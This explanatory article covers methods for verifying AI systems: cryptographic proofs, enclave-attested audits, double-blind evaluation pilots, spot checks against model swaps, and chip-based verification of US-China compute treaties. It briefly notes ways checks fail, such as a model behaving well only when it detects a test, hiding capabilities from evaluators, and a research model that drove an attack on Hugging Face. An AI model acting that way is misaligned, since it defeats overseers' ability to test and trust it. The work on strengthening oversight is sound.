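In the bank's example, p is a 77-digit number. Even for a polynomial of degree 1 million, a false proof would pass less than once in 10⁷⁰ attempts. In practice, software derives the random point from a hash of the bank's commitments, so the bank can't choose the point, and the auditor can check the proof months later without contacting the bank.

Neural networks also contain steps that aren't additions or multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For these, the bank proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table prepared in advance. The calculation uses only whole numbers, so the bank has to scale and round the weights, which can cause errors of up to 0.1 percent. On a credit score of 600, that is 0.6 points, which could matter to an applicant at the cut-off.

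### How long a proof takes

Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a small neural network for credit risk with about 7,800 weights. Running it takes 7 millionths of a second, and proving the result takes 0.74 seconds, about 110,000 times as long. Checking the proof takes 0.15 seconds, so a regulator with an ordinary computer could check thousands a day.

An image-recognition model with 3.5 million weights took 7.8 seconds to prove. A version with 415,000 weights took just as long, although it needs only about a thirtieth of the multiplications. According to the paper, this is because the software had padded both calculations to the same size. Each version ran only once, so it would be worth repeating the test before relying on this figure.

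Language models are much harder to check this way. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that the zkLLM system needs roughly 15 minutes to prove one run of the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model on an input of 2,048 tokens. Running the model without a proof takes less than 0.1 seconds per token. At 15 minutes each, proving a model's answers to 2,000 requests about chemical weapons would take one machine about three weeks.

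*NanoZK* (2026) proves that a language model's calculations are correct one layer at a time, which should make the work easier to divide between machines. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such proofs as too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of weights. For now, these proofs are much more practical for a bank's scoring model than for a leading chatbot.

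### Proofs about training data

A novelist who wants to know whether a model learned from her book needs a proof about training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that can provide one for small models. The developer commits to the model's weights and every item in its training data, and proves that training on these items produced those weights. The novelist then supplies a program that searches for passages from her book. The developer runs it on the hidden data and returns the answer with another proof. She would learn whether her book is in the data without seeing the rest, although ZkAudit does reveal the model's architecture.

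Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision. The cheapest audits cost $10 for a simple film recommender and $108 for an image classifier. A developer can reduce the cost by starting from a public model and proving only the training it added, but then the proof doesn't cover the data used to train the public model.

Ten million steps at 47.5 seconds each would take one machine 15 years, and training a large language model involves far more computation than that. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes later work as trying to get beyond "toy training workloads". It also mentions a system that can prove a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints, which is closer to what a welfare office might use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a more efficient proof of training for large language models, but its code is to be released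 only after peer review.

### How a chip can vouch for a test

Attested audits rely on hardware instead and are much faster. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. A protected area of the chip, called an enclave, encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. As the enclave's software loads, the system hashes each layer, and the chip signs the list of hashes. An auditor who has the source code can build the same software herself, compare the hashes, and send her test questions only if they match.

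*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use an enclave to test a model that the auditor never sees. The developer sends the encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with a signed statement that contains hashes of the model, the test and the result. Customers who later use the model in an enclave can get a similar statement with each answer, showing that the answer came from the audited model.

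The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1, with 8 billion weights, on Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics chip. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without an enclave, compared with the same graphics chip. The enclave only roughly doubled the cost, so most of the extra expense came from using ordinary processors.

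Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. The enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but the audit is only approximate for customers who use the full model.

Newer graphics chips also have enclaves. NVIDIA, which makes them, estimates that using the enclaves slows processing by less than 5 percent. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished system on such chips to cost perhaps five times as much as running a model normally. Neither figure comes from a complete audit of a large model, so the true overhead could be well above NVIDIA's estimate.

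### Sending the auditor's code to the data

Amsterdam used a simple form of remote analysis when it ran reporters' tests on its welfare data and returned only the totals. OpenMined, a non-profit, develops software called PySyft to make such arrangements routine. The auditor first gets invented data with the same structure as the real data, to write and test her code on. The company reviews and approves the code, runs it on the real data and releases the result. It can also add a little random noise to the totals to make it hard to deduce anything about any one person.

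The UK government's profile *OpenMined* describes a pilot that ended in November 2023 and gave four outside researchers access to PySyft. OpenMined had installed PySyft at the video site Dailymotion and at LinkedIn to let outsiders study recommendation systems. The pilot was part of an initiative by the Christchurch Call, which *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes as a coalition against extremist content online.

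This arrangement keeps the company's secrets fairly safe but gives the auditor less protection. The company reads her code, decides whether to run it, and could run it on cleaner data than its real records. Running the code in an enclave partly helps, because the chip can confirm which code ran on which file.

### The pilots with Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenMined combined remote analysis with an enclave in a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the partners used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for their secrets. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

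In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights. AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops benchmarks, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The system was designed to keep Google from seeing the evaluators' prompts.

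*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has trained on the test questions to a student who saw the exam in advance. Double-blind evaluation is valuable for private tests like AISI's hacking tasks because it keeps the questions from the company.

The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. In principle, an enclave protects an evaluator unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude against her. But here Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this increased the trust placed in Google. It also says that outsiders couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and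 accepted the arrangement. The technical report, which Google, OpenMined and the evaluators wrote together, gives no scores for the model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips, with protected connections between them. In January 2026, before this pilot, Brundage and colleagues wrote that audits at the higher assurance levels would probably depend on confidential evaluations, and that these would have to become significantly more efficient to work for the most advanced models.

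### Whom the auditor still has to trust

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. Anyone who obtains the manufacturer's keys can forge signatures, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws that let attackers read or interfere with protected memory. Auditors also can't inspect the chip's lowest-level software, because the manufacturer keeps it closed. A British auditor may be willing to trust an American chip maker, but rival governments checking each other's AI chips might not be.

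Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' chips, so that a reader who distrusts one can rely on another. But this puts the model and the test in several places, and a flaw in any one chip could expose them.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on a chip maker, but the system in the bank's example starts from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. ZkAudit can use numbers that more than 75 participants generated together, which are safe if at least one participant destroyed their share. A powerful enough quantum computer could also break the bank's system, but Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk because they expect the proof to matter for only five to ten years. Other systems avoid both problems, but their proofs are larger and take longer to check.

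### Spot checks for a swapped model

A company could have its approved model audited and then quietly answer some customers with a cheaper one. *NanoZK* notes that only contracts deter this today. Proving that every answer came from the approved model would be too expensive for most services, but an auditor can learn a lot from a random sample of answers.

The company first records every question and answer in a chain of hashes, which prevents it from changing them later. The auditor then picks 300 at random, and the company has to prove that the committed model produced each answer. If it used another model for 1 percent of queries, each check has a 99 percent chance of missing the swap, so

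P(at least one swap found) = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The 300 proofs would take under four minutes for the small credit model. At zkLLM's speed, they would take one machine about 75 hours.

The auditor has to choose the sample after the company has recorded its answers, because if the company knew her choices beforehand, it could use the right model for those queries alone. Rare swaps need more checks. If the company swapped the model on 0.1 percent of queries, she would need about 3,000 checks for the same 95 percent chance of catching a swap. If she suspects that the bank uses a harsher model for one district, she should take her 300 cases from that district. Customers need a way to confirm that their own queries are in the record, because she can't sample a query that the company left out.

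### What a valid proof leaves open

None of these methods establishes whether the test was good. A developer could prove a high refusal rate on requests that are very easy to refuse, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass an attested audit.

The data may be false too. If the bank enters the wrong income for an applicant, it can still prove that the approved model calculated her score correctly. A regulator can prevent this in a test by supplying the cases itself, but it can't do that in everyday lending. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also say that ZkAudit doesn't protect against manipulated training data. A developer could reword the novelist's book slightly before committing to the dataset, and a search for exact passages would then find nothing.

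A company could also prove something about one model and then use another. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran software that behaved differently during official tests. They recommend attesting the live service as well, which would show customers that the audited model is answering them. This works only for services that the company chooses to run in enclaves. The research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, so nobody outside OpenAI would have received an attestation for it. To find such a model, an overseer would need access to the company or a reliable account of what its chips were doing.

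## Verifying AI agreements between states

States that agreed to limit AI would need a reliable account of each other's chips. No treaty limits the training of AI models today. If the United States and China banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the amount above which EU law presumes systemic risk, each would want evidence that the other wasn't secretly exceeding the limit.

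### Why the limit would be on computing

A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power to build a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but the chips that supply computing power are physical objects that inspectors can count. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare their count with the makers' sales records. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, builds its main proposals around chips because they are easier to control than data or algorithms.

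The amount of computing in a training run is

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r is the most operations each can do per second, u is the share of that maximum the training achieves, and t is the time in seconds. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and training achieves 40 percent of that. To reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a country would need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A site like that needs large power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.

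But the same 32,000 chips could spend the 90 days answering chatbot users' questions, which the treaty would allow. Because a chip count shows only what a country is capable of, the other side also has to find out how the chips were used.

### What the Oxford report found

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some agreements would need large investments first. Rules about computing in data centres, such as the ban in the example, could become verifiable within a few years if states made a serious effort. Detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields, especially weapons, would remain very hard to verify for technical and political reasons. They also find that research and policy work now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a threat to states' security.

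| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge | Knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Sharing resources | AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pooling resources | Work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
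| Preparing for emergencies | Detecting and responding to dangerous computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulation | Computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulation | AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited degree | To a limited degree |

The researchers wanted conclusions that would survive changes in technology and politics, so they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
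- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same amount of computing produces much more capable models.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for work that involves secrets.
- Future treaties may need detailed rules even for this secret work.

The report makes more optimistic assumptions about cooperation. Its schemes for checking computing work only if each country lets the other inspect all the relevant hardware and monitor it continuously.

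### Declarations, inspections and informants

Under the treaty, each country would first declare its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install monitoring equipment to detect any rewiring after they left. Each country would also use its own satellites and spies to look for sites the other had not declared. These checks would make a false declaration harder to hide, but they could not reliably show everything a rival's data centres compute.

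States could verify an AI agreement partly through access to staff, who have inside knowledge of the AI work. Harack and colleagues note that states could set up these checks fairly quickly, which makes them useful early on or as a second source of evidence. They advise against relying on these checks alone, because staff can be unreliable and may give away secrets.

The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants who report illegal chip exports between 10 and 30 percent of the fines the government collects, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards would probably do less to enforce a treaty, because an engineer who exposed her own government's secret training run might go to prison.

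### Records of what the chips computed

To show what a data centre was doing without handing over its secrets, the report proposes a system that works roughly as follows:

1. While the data centre runs, devices on its network, or security features already in some chips, produce hashes of the code, weights and other data involved.
2. The other country receives the hashes as a commitment to the data.
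3. The operator later brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. If the hashes match, these are the data that the chips used.
4. The other country's tests run on the data there, and only the results come out.

One useful test would be to rerun a small part of the work. If the operator says its chips were running a chatbot, inspectors at the neutral data centre could take a randomly chosen minute of recorded work, put the same inputs through the declared program and compare the results with the recorded outputs. They wouldn't match if the chips had been training a model instead. The inspectors would have to allow for small rounding differences between chips.

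As with spot checks for a swapped model, a fairly small random sample would probably be enough to detect a banned training run. Suppose a country's declared chips do 2 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and a banned run would take up at least 5 percent of that work. Inspectors who checked 59 random samples of the work would have about a 95 percent chance of finding part of the run. Sampling would not detect training on chips that the country had not declared.

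### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

Inspectors also need to know whether chips have moved since the last visit. A server can check this remotely by sending the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, and no signal is faster. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the distance d between the server and the chip is therefore

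d ≤ 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km

Light travels about two thirds as fast in a fibre-optic cable as in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious inspector would use 1,500 km, because part of the route could be a radio link, which is faster than fibre.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be there, because the signal can't travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is outside mainland China. A slow reply proves little, since the owner can delay it and a chip in Singapore might just have a bad connection. Timing the replies to several servers narrows down the location.

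A quick reply is convincing evidence of a chip's location only if the key has stayed inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could use a computer in Singapore to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from Tech Times. In fibre, 32 km adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so slight network congestion could hide the difference between two nearby data centres. The method also can't show who is using a chip, and the user may be renting it from another country.

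### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's software

The United States is working on location checks to keep smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that tracks the location or monitors the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

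*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the act that a House committee passed in March, which would accept "periodic" audits at the buyer's site instead of timing signals. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive, so visits should be random or at very short notice. The same applies to treaty inspections.

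In the March version, the department has up to a year after the act becomes law to impose the requirement, and companies must report signs of tampering. The department may also keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a treaty later. It would give inspectors a useful start, but it wouldn't cover chips that American companies use at home or those that Chinese companies make.

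The US Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, but the company's later actions support his account.

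NVIDIA first presented its monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service for keeping data centres running smoothly. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers, according to The Decoder. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares its accuracy to that of locating a computer by its internet address, which is usually accurate enough to identify the country.

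On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to combat chip smuggling. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and that NVIDIA will keep checking customers' sites in person. NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses. According to NVIDIA, attestation works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so the software can't provide the same cryptographic evidence for the older Hopper generation.

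The software may catch some smuggling, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty. China is unlikely to accept evidence that an American company collects and checks on its own servers, and the United States would presumably object to a similar system from Huawei.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the tools it uses and looks for a counterpart to each in AI. For each one, she considers how hard it would be to build, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want it and how long it would take. She discusses three in detail:

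| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, research papers, patents and chip shipments, sorted by country and company | High | Independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports from states | Developers publish more about incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium | It depends on companies' willingness |
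| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low | No international body has the power to demand it |

Many of the IAEA's tools measure nuclear material, and these are harder to adapt to AI than its tools for collecting and comparing information. Chips give off no distinctive radiation, and a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything from the site.

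The easiest of these tools would reveal the least about a secret training run. The ban would need the hardware list, which Krawec rates lowest because there is no institution for it. A treaty could create one, and listing hardware is much simpler than rerunning parts of the computations run on it.

The IAEA's strength is comparing countries' reports with its inspectors' measurements and information from other sources. Chip inspectors could similarly add up the chips a country has bought or made, subtract those it has sold or scrapped, and compare the result with its declaration. If a country should have 1 million chips but declares 940,000, the missing 60,000 could complete the banned run in about 48 days.

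### Hidden sites and better algorithms

A country could divide its 32,000 chips among 32 sites. Each would draw only about 1.4 megawatts, so it would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary industrial building in satellite images. Harack and colleagues anticipate this and want verification to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Inspectors would still have to find undeclared sites, mainly by looking for missing chips.

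Smuggling makes chips difficult to count. The office of Mike Rounds, who introduced the Senate bill on informants, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. At $30,000 a chip, eight such deals would buy about 27,000 chips, nearly enough for the banned run. The most powerful gaming chips are almost as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty would have to count them too or make manufacturers limit what they can do. Good sales records would gradually improve the count, but inspectors would remain unsure about older chips for years.

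Better algorithms could undermine the limit. If they halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today. The countries could lower the limit, but they would then have to inspect many more sites, because the smaller run needs only about 4,000 chips for 90 days.

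A treaty could instead regulate how developers train models or which safety tests the models must pass, since the records in the Oxford scheme would cover more than the amount of computing used. Better algorithms would then be less of a loophole, but inspectors would face the same problem as AISI and METR, which is that a model may hide what it can do.

### Spying and the time it would take

An inspector who learns enough to verify the treaty may also learn military secrets or how to copy a rival's best model. The report's main answers to this problem are the neutral data centre and delaying checks until the information is less sensitive. It also suggests research into monitoring data centres built in shipping containers, which armies could move to secret locations.

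These answers are promising but incomplete. The neutral data centre would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets, so capable intelligence services would try to break into it. Harack and colleagues list protection against extremely sophisticated cyberattacks among the problems that need more research. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to bring the data there, but they are far too slow for training runs of this size.

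The time needed depends on where the verification hardware goes. New features on AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Rivals also might not trust them, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate devices on the network can use older chip technology, which the two countries could manufacture together. The report says these devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install. That looks optimistic for a whole country's data centres, and the report says many questions about cost, difficulty and time at that scale are unanswered.

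Enclaves on existing chips could be used sooner, but only some chips have them. A treaty would also need assurance close to Brundage and colleagues' highest level, which nobody can yet provide even inside one willing company. Countries that want to verify a ban in 2030 should therefore start building and testing the equipment well before they agree on the ban.

### What the United States and China have discussed

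Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a way to communicate about incidents, with more talks in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

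US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the clearest account of the agenda. He said future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, summarised in Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping people in control of the technology. Exchanging good practice needs little verification, because neither country promises any restraint.

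The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough, though China said they had promised more cooperation on AI. Xi called for coordination against safety risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The topics the two governments have made public don't include inspections of data centres or limits on training.

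Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can bear at present, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the planned channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. California already requires such reports, but it usually gives developers 15 days from discovery to file them. If Washington relied on those reports, its warning could reach Beijing weeks after an attack.
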